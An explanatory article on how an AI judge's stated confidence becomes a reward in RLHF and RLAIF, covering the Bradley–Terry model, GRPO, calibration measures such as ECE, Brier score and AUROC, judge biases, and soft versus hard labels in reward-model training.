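# How much to trust an uncalibrated AI judge as the reward signal in RLHF

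## How an AI judge's verdict becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. Developers use it for tasks such as summarizing or giving advice, where nobody can write an exact test for a good answer. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another language model, the judge, compares the answers instead. The judge is cheap to run and can attach a probability to each verdict, such as 95% that answer A is better than answer B. That probability is often higher than the judge's accuracy justifies, and the harm this causes depends on how training uses the probability.

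### RLHF in three steps

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. First, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model on those comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Finally, the original language model, now called the "policy", generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) derives the mathematics of each step.

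The reward model rests on an assumption about how comparisons come out, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of about 2.9 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the scores have no natural zero. To fit the model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

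The most common practice, according to Lambert, is to reduce graded preferences to a chosen and a rejected answer, so the data doesn't show whether the labeller was hesitant or certain. Meta tried to keep this information when it trained Llama 2, by requiring a wider score gap between two answers when people preferred one more strongly. It dropped this requirement in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

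In the third step, a policy that chased the score alone could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to rate highly. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from its starting point. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref a frozen copy of the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of that distance.

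This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging turns it into a single KL divergence between the policy and a certain target distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is the target itself:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, the starting model might produce two responses equally often, one with a reward of 0.9 and the other with a reward of 0.6. The optimal policy then produces the first about 2.7 times as often as the second if β is 0.3, and about 20 times as often if β is 0.1. This ratio grows exponentially with the reward gap, so the size of the gap matters as well as its sign.

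The formula describes the limit of training, and real runs can stop far short of it. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small model for 100 steps with β at 0.001. Under the formula, a reward gap of 0.3 at that setting would make the better response e^300 times as likely, which is far more than 100 steps can achieve. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut that uses the same solution in reverse. It expresses the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, inserts that into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy on the pairs, with no separate reward model.

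Where developers do run reinforcement learning, many use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, each response receives a reward, and the optimiser works from how each compares with the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A response with a positive advantage A_i becomes more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, so that A_i = r_i − mean. The choice looks like a technicality, but it decides how much of a judge's confidence survives into training:

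| Scores for four responses | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.70 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.10, 0, 0, −0.10 |
| 0.95, 0.50, 0.50, 0.05 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | 0.45, 0, 0, −0.45 |

With division, a judge that barely separates the responses affects the policy as much as one that separates them widely. Without it, the judge that separates them widely pushes the policy four and a half times as hard. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out the division so that their reward would keep its own scale in the update. Lambert points out that division gives extra weight to prompts where almost all the responses do about equally well. But those include the hard prompts where only one response succeeds and there is most to learn, so leaving division out has a drawback too.

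If every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This often happens on hard problems when a program marks answers only as right or wrong, because all the attempts fail. A judge that gives graded scores can still distinguish between the failed attempts, which is part of its appeal even in mathematics.

### Where the judge enters

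Developers can use an AI judge for the first step, labelling the pairs used to train the reward model, and keep the rest of the pipeline unchanged. They can also replace the reward model with the judge, which then scores each of the policy's responses during training.

Much of the interest in AI judges comes from their low cost. Lambert's textbook estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent. It also gives a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This matters for a reward because noise tends to average out over many pairs, but bias does not.

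Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first large documented use of an AI judge as a labeller. The judge receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. In early versions, the developers compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) "A" and "B". Now the judge more often writes out its reasoning before it chooses.

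Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI labels with human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained small PaLM 2 models, from a Google family now several generations old, to summarise Reddit posts using labels from either people or a larger PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy to the supervised baseline, the same model before reinforcement learning, 71% of the time, and the human-labelled policy to that baseline 73% of the time, a difference within chance. When they compared the two policies directly, they preferred each half the time. On helpful dialogue, evaluators preferred the AI-labelled policy to the baseline 63% of the time and the human-labelled policy 64% of the time. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of the AI-labelled policy's responses were harmless, compared with 76% for the human-labelled policy and 64% for the baseline.

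"RLAIF vs. RLHF: Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with AI Feedback" also tested direct RLAIF, which uses the judge's score itself as the reward. A reward model learns from responses that the policy wrote before training, and the policy's new responses look less and less like them as it changes. A judge that scores responses directly avoids this problem because it isn't trained on those earlier responses. With a small judge, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. They preferred them 60% of the time to summaries from a policy whose reward model had learned from a judge of the same size. The drawback is that the judge must run on every response during training.

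These results made AI labels a credible substitute for human ones, but they are weaker evidence on whether the judge's probabilities could be trusted. Lee and colleagues measured the quality of the labels by rounding each one to a binary choice and comparing it with the human verdict, so a 0.6 and a 0.99 counted the same.

### Getting a number out of a judge

Before it writes each token, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Lee and colleagues ended their prompt at the point where the judge had to name the better response, took the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", and rescaled them to add up to one. Judges, especially smaller ones, tend to prefer the response in a particular position, so they ran every pair twice with the order reversed and averaged the two results. If a summary gets 0.9 when shown first and 0.6 when shown second, the reward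 model trains on 0.75, which depends on both the quality of the summary and the judge's sensitivity to order.

Having the judge write a rationale before the final token also brought its choices closer to people's. But the token's probability then means something slightly different, because it depends on the rationale. If the rationale has already named a winner, it largely determines the final token.

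A developer can instead ask the judge how sure it is. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared economics papers by AI systems with papers by people. Its judge read two papers at a time, picked a winner and reported high, medium or low confidence. It judged each pair in both orders, and the match counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The study used these verdicts for evaluation, not to train a policy. To train on such verdicts, a developer would first have to assign a number to each confidence level.

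A developer can sample a judge's verdict several times and count the results as votes. DeepSeek used this method in 2024 to have its model judge its own answers to open-ended questions. In *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), taking the majority of six samples raised the model's average on RewardBench, a benchmark of how often a judge picks the right answer from a pair, from 87.0 to 89.6. A majority only gives a winner, but the share of votes can serve as a probability, with five votes out of six read as 0.83. The share is informative only if the samples can differ. Lambert mentions a common trick of setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that ratings vary less. At that setting, nearly all the votes agree even when the case is doubtful.

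For direct RLAIF there is no pair to compare, so Lee and colleagues asked for a rating from 1 to 10. They took the probability of each possible rating and computed the average those probabilities imply:

s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i|y, x), for i from 1 to 10

The judge's average rating, weighted by the probability it gave each possible rating, was then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, a judge that puts 50% of its probability on 8, 30% on 9 and 20% on 5 has an average of 7.7, which becomes about 0.49 if 1 maps to −1 and 10 maps to 1. The average uses more information than the most likely rating alone, but it hides the spread. A judge that puts all its probability on 7 produces the same reward as one split evenly between 4 and 10. A rating of 7 is also not a probability, so checking it against how often the judge is right requires first defining the event it predicts.

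These readings can disagree, even for one judge and one pair of answers. A judge may give its answer token a probability of 0.98, report "medium" confidence when asked, and choose that same answer in four of six votes.

### Judges and rubrics in current training

Much of the recent growth in AI feedback comes through rubrics, which are lists of criteria that developers write, or have a model write, for a particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It has hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts from different cultures and periods, and softer principles about clarity and engaging language. The judge decides how far a response meets each criterion, and the results add up to a reward. Some criteria can be checked almost mechanically, but others require as much judgment as an open comparison.

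According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues. The survey cautions that companies often document these practices only partly. Lambert reports that Anthropic has continued to use Constitutional AI to train Claude.

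DeepSeek has gone furthest in its published account. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek's engineers wrote rubric-guided training data and had the policy itself act as the judge, using reinforcement learning to train both its judging and its answers. They trained specialist models at this stage with GRPO, then merged the skills of more than ten of them into one model, so what a specialist learned from its judge could pass into the final model. The paper credits this setup with "highly robust scoring" and reports that it needed few human annotations, but gives no figure for calibration.

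Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, also relies on judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe how Kimi K2 compared its own responses in pairs against a set of rubrics. For the 2.8-trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K3* (2026), the judge is an agent that writes a rubric and ranks candidate responses through a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that none of the reports on these systems, including DeepSeek-V4's, states whether the judge's scores are calibrated. Among earlier studies that used a judge's probabilities as a reward, they found none that had measured calibration on the responses the policy wrote during training. They work for FuturixAI, which built its own calibrated judge, so they have reason to stress the gap, but their claim would be easy to refute with a published calibration figure.

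*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several frontier models score the same responses, took the median credit for each criterion, and trained a smaller judge by reinforcement learning to reproduce it. The median reduces the effect of any one model's errors, but it cannot remove an error that most of the models share. Even a judge that matches the median perfectly has only been shown to agree with those models, and their accuracy has to be checked separately.

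Suppose a judge returns 0.95. As a label on a pair, this pulls the reward model towards a score gap of about 2.9. As a direct score, it goes into the group average and from there into the advantage. No term in the Bradley–Terry loss, the KL-regularised objective or GRPO depends on whether verdicts at 0.95 are right 95% of the time, so training receives the same 0.95 even if they are right only 75% of the time.

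## What calibration means for a judge

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Of all the verdicts it gave at 80%, about 80% should be correct. To put this exactly, let p be the judge's probability that response B is better than response A, and let Y be 1 if B is better and 0 if A is. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, give the condition as

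E[Y | p = c] = c, for every c between 0 and 1

The left side is the average of Y over all pairs to which the judge gave probability c. If that average is 0.75 for the pairs where the judge returned 0.95, the condition fails.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers, as Brom and Weigang point out in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), so a single verdict cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Calibration also depends on which pairs are in the group, so the same judge may be calibrated on arithmetic and badly overconfident on code.

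### Measuring the error

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses and gives each verdict one of three confidence levels. Confidence here means the probability the judge assigns to its pick being the better response, so a probability of 0.05 for B counts as 95% confidence in A.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
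| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and n is the total. For this judge it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence in each verdict, p_i, and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

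Brier = (1/n) · Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, a correct verdict has a squared error of 0.0025 and a wrong one has 0.9025. A judge that always states 95% confidence but is right 77.5% of the time therefore scores 0.205, while a judge that always states 50% scores 0.25.

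ECE is easier to read, but it changes with the choice of bins, and it comes out too high when the bins hold few verdicts. The Brier score avoids both problems and also rewards honest probabilities. If a verdict has a true chance q of being correct and the judge states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If a judge assigns probability p to an outcome that occurs with probability q, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This score is lowest when p equals q, which makes it a proper scoring rule. The term q(1 − q) remains even if the judge is perfectly calibrated, so a high Brier score can come from hard questions as well as from bad probabilities.

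### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Developers often want to know which verdicts are most likely to be wrong, for example so that a person can review them. This requires confidence scores that rank correct verdicts above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

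The four judges below pick the same response in each of 100 pairs, and 73 of those picks are correct. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 80% or 95%, as above | 0.105 | 0.205 | 0.60 |
| 60%, 70% or 80% instead | 0 | 0.191 | 0.60 |
| Always 73% | 0 | 0.197 | 0.50 |
| 99% if correct, 90% if wrong | 0.25 | 0.219 | 1.00 |

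The judge that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on ECE alone. This judge also has a better Brier score than the original judge. The judge in the last row has the worst ECE and Brier score, but a confidence threshold of 95% would perfectly separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

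The top two rows have the same AUROC because their confidence scores rank the verdicts in the same order. Any strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, as Afrin and Shihab note in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026). Temperature scaling and similar repairs can therefore correct a judge's probabilities without changing how it ranks its verdicts.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by answering 50% every time. Still, its AUROC was 0.71, so the estimates were a fair guide to which conjectures to try first.

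*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with human preferences on the MT-Bench benchmark and found that they agreed 73% of the time. The judge's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.146 and an AUROC of 0.497, so it was no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. The probability of the judge's answer token had a worse ECE, 0.239, but a better AUROC, 0.658. Which of the two is better depends on the use. A developer who uses the confidence itself as the reward needs its value to be accurate, but one who only wants to drop the most doubtful tenth of the verdicts needs it to rank them well.

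Errors can also cancel out in the average. A judge that states 80% confidence in every verdict might be right 70% of the time when it picks the longer response and 90% of the time when it picks the shorter one. If it picks each equally often, its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident when it picks the longer one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines a judge's biases as this kind of miscalibration within a group of verdicts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found an example among models that flag unsafe content. Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, so its ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones, both far from the pooled figure of 0.37.

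### What a verdict of 0.6 means

All of these measures need a definition of "correct". For a mathematics problem, an answer key settles which response is better. For two poems or two pieces of personal advice, the only standard may be what people prefer, and people differ. Li and colleagues therefore define the target as the probability, written p*, that a randomly chosen member of some population would prefer B.

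A judge calibrated to the truth and a judge calibrated to a population can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of answers. Suppose 70% of readers prefer answer B, a fluent medical answer with a serious mistake, to answer A. The judge calibrated to readers should return 0.7 for B, while the one calibrated to the truth should return close to 0. A developer has to decide whether training should reward truth or reader preference before asking whether the judge is calibrated.

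A common compromise counts a verdict as correct if it matches the majority of the human raters. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that this is unsound when people really disagree. If 60% of people prefer B on every pair in a group, the majority label is always B. A judge that correctly gives B a probability of 0.6 matches that label every time, so it looks underconfident by 40 percentage points.

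Now take 100 pairs for which a judge returns 0.6. One possibility is that people are split 60 to 40 on every pair. Another is that people agree on every pair, all preferring B on 60 pairs and A on the other 40, and the judge cannot tell which pairs are which. It is calibrated in both cases. In the case of the split, the uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it lies in the thing judged. Where people agree and the judge cannot tell what they prefer, it is epistemic: it comes from missing knowledge, and more information could remove it. The variance of the votes divides into the same two parts:

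Var(Y) = E[p*(1 − p*)] + Var(p*)

The total variance is 0.24 either way. If people are split, p* is 0.6 for every pair, and all the variance is in the first, aleatoric term. If they agree, p* is always 0 or 1, and all the variance is in the second, epistemic term.

With one vote per pair, both cases produce about 60 votes for B, so neither ECE nor the Brier score can distinguish them. A second vote on each pair would distinguish them, because two random voters agree 52% of the time if people are split 60 to 40, and every time if everyone agrees. Most preference data has too few votes per pair for this, so p* stays unknown for any particular pair. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids the problem by using artificial text cases generated by a process whose probabilities are known exactly, but these cases are template memos, which are very different from chat responses.

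A developer who sees only a judge's probability of 0.6 can't tell whether people are split or the judge lacks knowledge, and the two cases call for different treatment. If people are split, a stronger judge won't reduce the uncertainty, and the reward model should learn that the responses are nearly equal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 0.6 corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.4. If the judge lacks knowledge, the true gap could be large in either direction, so it makes sense to consult a stronger judge, a search tool or a person.

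Calibration also depends on whose votes define p*. Li and colleagues collected ten votes on each pair for their tests from a Gemini model that played a randomly chosen persona for each vote. Their judges were therefore calibrated to a simulated population, which may not split in the same proportions as real people.

### How far current judges fall short

Most of the judges that researchers have measured are overconfident, but by very different amounts. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, October 2026) reports one of the largest recent gaps, for an 8-billion-parameter model that picks the response whose internal representation is closest to the question's. On six public benchmarks, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.24 to 0.40. But it was a very poor judge, choosing the better of two responses only 48% to 59% of the time, so these results are weak evidence about stronger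 judges. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.06 or less, but its confidence still distinguished correct choices from incorrect ones better than chance on only three of the six benchmarks, with AUROCs of about 0.6.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight more capable judges on 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected response. These judges are "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Their ECE ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. The worst, Solar Decide, was right 67% of the time, though its average confidence was 90%. Labeling errors may explain some of the miscalibration, since Lukassen et al. warn that some rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a judge that was 95% confident and really right 95% of the time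 would match the labels only 86% of the time and would look overconfident by nine points.

Kev 4B, one of the eight models, was 99% accurate on easier pairs, where one answer was plainly clearer than the other, but had an ECE of 0.20. With accuracy that high, nearly all of the gap between its confidence and its accuracy must be underconfidence. The study also ran five general-purpose language models from 2026 as judges but recorded only their verdicts, so it gives no calibration figures for them.

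There is more evidence on how well models judge their own answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Only one set, HaluEval, resembled a judge's work, because the models rated answers that someone else had supplied. About half of those answers were false, and the models were overconfident in their ratings.

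ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested somewhat newer models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with one minute per question and internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 that comes from guessing at random and stating 25%. Larger models had better scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always improve on older ones. The worst score, 0.367, belonged to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest in the test. This matters for training because small, fast models are the ones developers can afford to run on every response.

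The most often quoted figures are older. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2025 in which GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39% on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs with one correct and one subtly wrong response. GPT-4o chose the correct response in about half of the pairs. The best models in the same test had an ECE of about 12%, and today's judges are several generations newer.

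How a developer reads the judge's confidence also matters. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares two readings on 490 pairs. When confidence was read from the answer token's probability, the top bin averaged 0.98, and the favoured response won 61% of the time. When the judge had to state a probability, the top bin averaged 0.88, and the favoured response won 76% of the time. Hu and Badshah and colleagues also found that stated confidence was closer to accuracy than token probabilities were. But given the chance-level AUROC in *SCOPE*, a stated probability can be about right on average without indicating which verdicts are correct.

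### Where the errors come from

One source of overconfidence is the judge's own written reasoning, which largely determines the final token. Suppose a judge writes a rationale for A 60% of the time and for B 40% of the time. After each rationale, the token for the favoured answer has a probability of about 0.98, but averaged over all rationales, the probability of A is only about 0.6. A developer who reads the token's probability after a single rationale therefore sees near-certainty, even though another rationale from the same judge could easily have favoured the other answer.

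This loss of information affects accuracy too. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that gave a verdict immediately were more accurate than judges that reasoned first in 30 of 40 comparisons, when the verdict was the average over the judge's probabilities. But reasoning can help when the judge states its confidence in words. In the tests by Li and colleagues, reasoning lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 0.118 to 0.087 for one small model and from 0.185 to 0.169 for another. Sampling many rationales and counting votes did worse than stated confidence with reasoning for both models, even with 30 samples, probably because a model's rationales tend to repeat the same mistakes, which makes a large majority weaker evidence than it looks.

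Another source is position bias, the sensitivity to order that led Lee and colleagues to run every pair in both orders. Doing this also tests calibration without labels. If a judge prefers A at 95% in one order and B at 95% in the other, exactly one verdict is right, so its accuracy on such pairs is 50% and it is overconfident by 45 points. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports this pattern in models that compared search results for relevance. In about three quarters of the cases where the models contradicted themselves, their confidence was above 0.95 both times.

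Position bias has become much weaker in strong judges. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the responses, beyond the number that changed when they only repeated the prompt. The excess was 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for the five language models from 2026. All eight typed decision models still showed the bias, with up to 24 changed verdicts in 100.

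AI judges still have difficulty when two responses are close in quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges, mostly from 2025, choose between summaries of equal length that were almost paraphrases of each other. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the choices. The judges tended to favour whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. According to the study, position decides the choice when the summaries barely differ in quality. A policy late in training often writes several similar responses to a prompt, so a judge used as the reward signal may have to compare many such pairs.

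A change in order can also move a probability without reversing the verdict. For the typical typed decision model, the probability moved by more than 0.10 while the choice stayed the same on roughly a fifth of the prompts. Changes in tone, fake citations and claims about what most people prefer caused the same kind of shift. An accuracy test would miss these shifts, but they would change the reward in a training run that uses the probability as its reward.

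As questions get harder, accuracy falls faster than confidence. Michael and colleagues showed this by asking models to predict how long a person of a given age and sex would live, using official life tables for the true probabilities. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34% confidence on average, but the true chance was under 10%. On easy questions they were underconfident. A single correction for overconfidence would therefore improve calibration on the hard questions but worsen it on the easy ones. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this task than chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04 against 0.15.

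For judges that use rubrics or written principles, the number of rules matters as well. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, a Princeton study from November, gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each judge checked every rule in a separate call and then checked the whole set at once. Since breaking any rule breaks the set, the verdict on the set should equal the harshest verdict on a single rule:

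Y_set = max(Y_1, …, Y_K)

where 1 means a violation, ½ means unsure and 0 means no violation. With two rules, this failed in roughly 10% to 30% of the conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57 it failed in 40% to 80%. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, and none when it saw the full list.

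Chance could explain part of this growth. If each check raised a false alarm 2% of the time, independently of the others, 57 checks would flag 68% of harmless conversations. But chance can't explain all of it, because the judges also changed their verdicts on individual rules. Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant shift, and the judges were nearly always more lenient when the list was longer. Making the judges go through the rules one by one before the final verdict reduced the inconsistency for three of them and increased it for two.

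The specification has no answer key, so the study cannot show whether the strict or the lenient verdicts are closer to what the specification's writers intended. But the two sets of verdicts cannot both be right, so a developer who has checked a judge on single criteria has little reason to expect the same error rate when the judge scores a response against a rubric of thirty criteria.

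## Training a reward model on a judge's stated confidence

When a reward model learns from a judge's verdicts, each stated probability sets a target for the gap between two scores. Let q be the label, meaning the judge's probability that response A is better than response B, and let g be the gap r_A − r_B. The usual loss for the pair is the cross-entropy:

ℓ(g) = −q log σ(g) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(g))

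With q = 1, this is the −log σ loss for a chosen and a rejected response. Its slope is σ(g) − q. If the reward model gives A a lower probability than the label does, the slope is negative and training widens the gap. If it gives A a higher probability, training narrows the gap. The two forces balance when σ(g) = q, which means

g = logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q))

where log is the natural logarithm. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers RLHF in one section, gets there by another route. It splits the loss into the KL divergence between the label and the model's probability, plus a term that depends only on the label. Training can reduce only the divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match.

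Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time on a certain kind of pair, but the judge's stated confidence in A is 95%. Training on that label pushes the reward gap between A and B toward log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The correct gap is log(0.73/0.27) = 0.99, so the reward model learns a gap about three times as large as it should be, and the optimal policy depends exponentially on this gap.

An error of a given size in the judge's probability distorts the reward gap more when the probability is near 0 or 1. Raising a label from 0.55 to 0.59 adds 0.16 to the gap, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 1.65. Judges make many of their errors near 0 or 1. In the comparison of 490 pairs described earlier, the judge's most confident labels were about 0.98, which would train the reward model towards a gap of 3.89. The favoured response won only 61% of the time in those cases, which corresponds to a gap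 of 0.45.

This derivation assumes the reward model can fit each kind of pair separately. In practice the model generalises across pairs, so it matters whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a judge might label 100 similar pairs on which everyone agrees which response is better. It gives 0.95 to the better response in 73 of them and 0.95 to the worse one in the other 27, with no pattern the reward model could learn. The average label for the better response is then 0.71, and the learned gap is about 0.88, which is too small for pairs on which everyone agrees. So an overconfident judge can produce an underconfident reward model if its errors are random. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, they don't cancel out and the learned gap stays inflated.

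The same algebra applies to DPO, the method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. The gap becomes

g = β · log[ π(A) π_ref(B) / (π_ref(A) π(B)) ]

and the loss again pulls it to logit(q). An inflated label therefore goes straight into the policy, and the developer has no separate scores to inspect or rescale first.

### Hard labels

A developer who keeps only the judge's choice rounds q to 0 or 1, so verdicts at 0.51 and 0.99 get the same label. For a label of 1, the slope of the loss is σ(g) − 1, which is negative for every finite gap g, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. In practice the gap stays finite because developers stop training early, penalise large scores or use a model that cannot fit every pair.

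Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if A beats B with probability 1, the optimal policy never produces B, whatever the KL coefficient. This can happen by accident when data is scarce. People might prefer A 80% of the time, but if the dataset has only a few votes on the pair and all of them favour A, the estimate is 100%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this than DPO because the reward model underfits such labels and keeps the scores moderate, while DPO has no reward model.

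Hard labels from people can still produce a well-calibrated reward model. If 73 of 100 people choose response A over response B on similar pairs, their hard labels average 0.73, and the reward model learns to score A 0.99 higher than B. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained reward models on crowdworkers' binary choices, then checked how often people preferred the higher-scoring response at each score gap. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

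This held only for responses like those in the training data. When the researchers looked only at pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised it. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the dataset has fewer of them, and two high scores tend to be close together. On a separate test set, the reward model was confidently wrong about three pairs, each pairing an honest but unhelpful answer with a fluent one that had subtle errors. In one, it strongly preferred an explanation of US presidential elections with the wrong number of electors over an admission of ignorance.

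The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each half of their data and used one of the two to train a policy. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training scored the policy's responses higher than the other did. Good calibration at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that the scores will be reliable later.

Hard human labels work because they vary, and a judge's hard labels lack that variety. If the judge picks A on every pair of a certain kind, all its hard labels for those pairs are 1, even if people would split 73 to 27. A reward model can be perfectly calibrated to such a judge and still predict people's preferences badly.

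### The Constitutional AI experiments

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) contains the best-known comparison of soft and hard labels from a judge. The aim was to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The policy wrote two responses to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour, and a pretrained language model judged them by a principle, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the judge's probabilities for the two options as soft labels. They trained a single reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

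Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and their check on a set of test comparisons supported this. It is much less safe to assume good calibration for the judges in the more recent tests described above.

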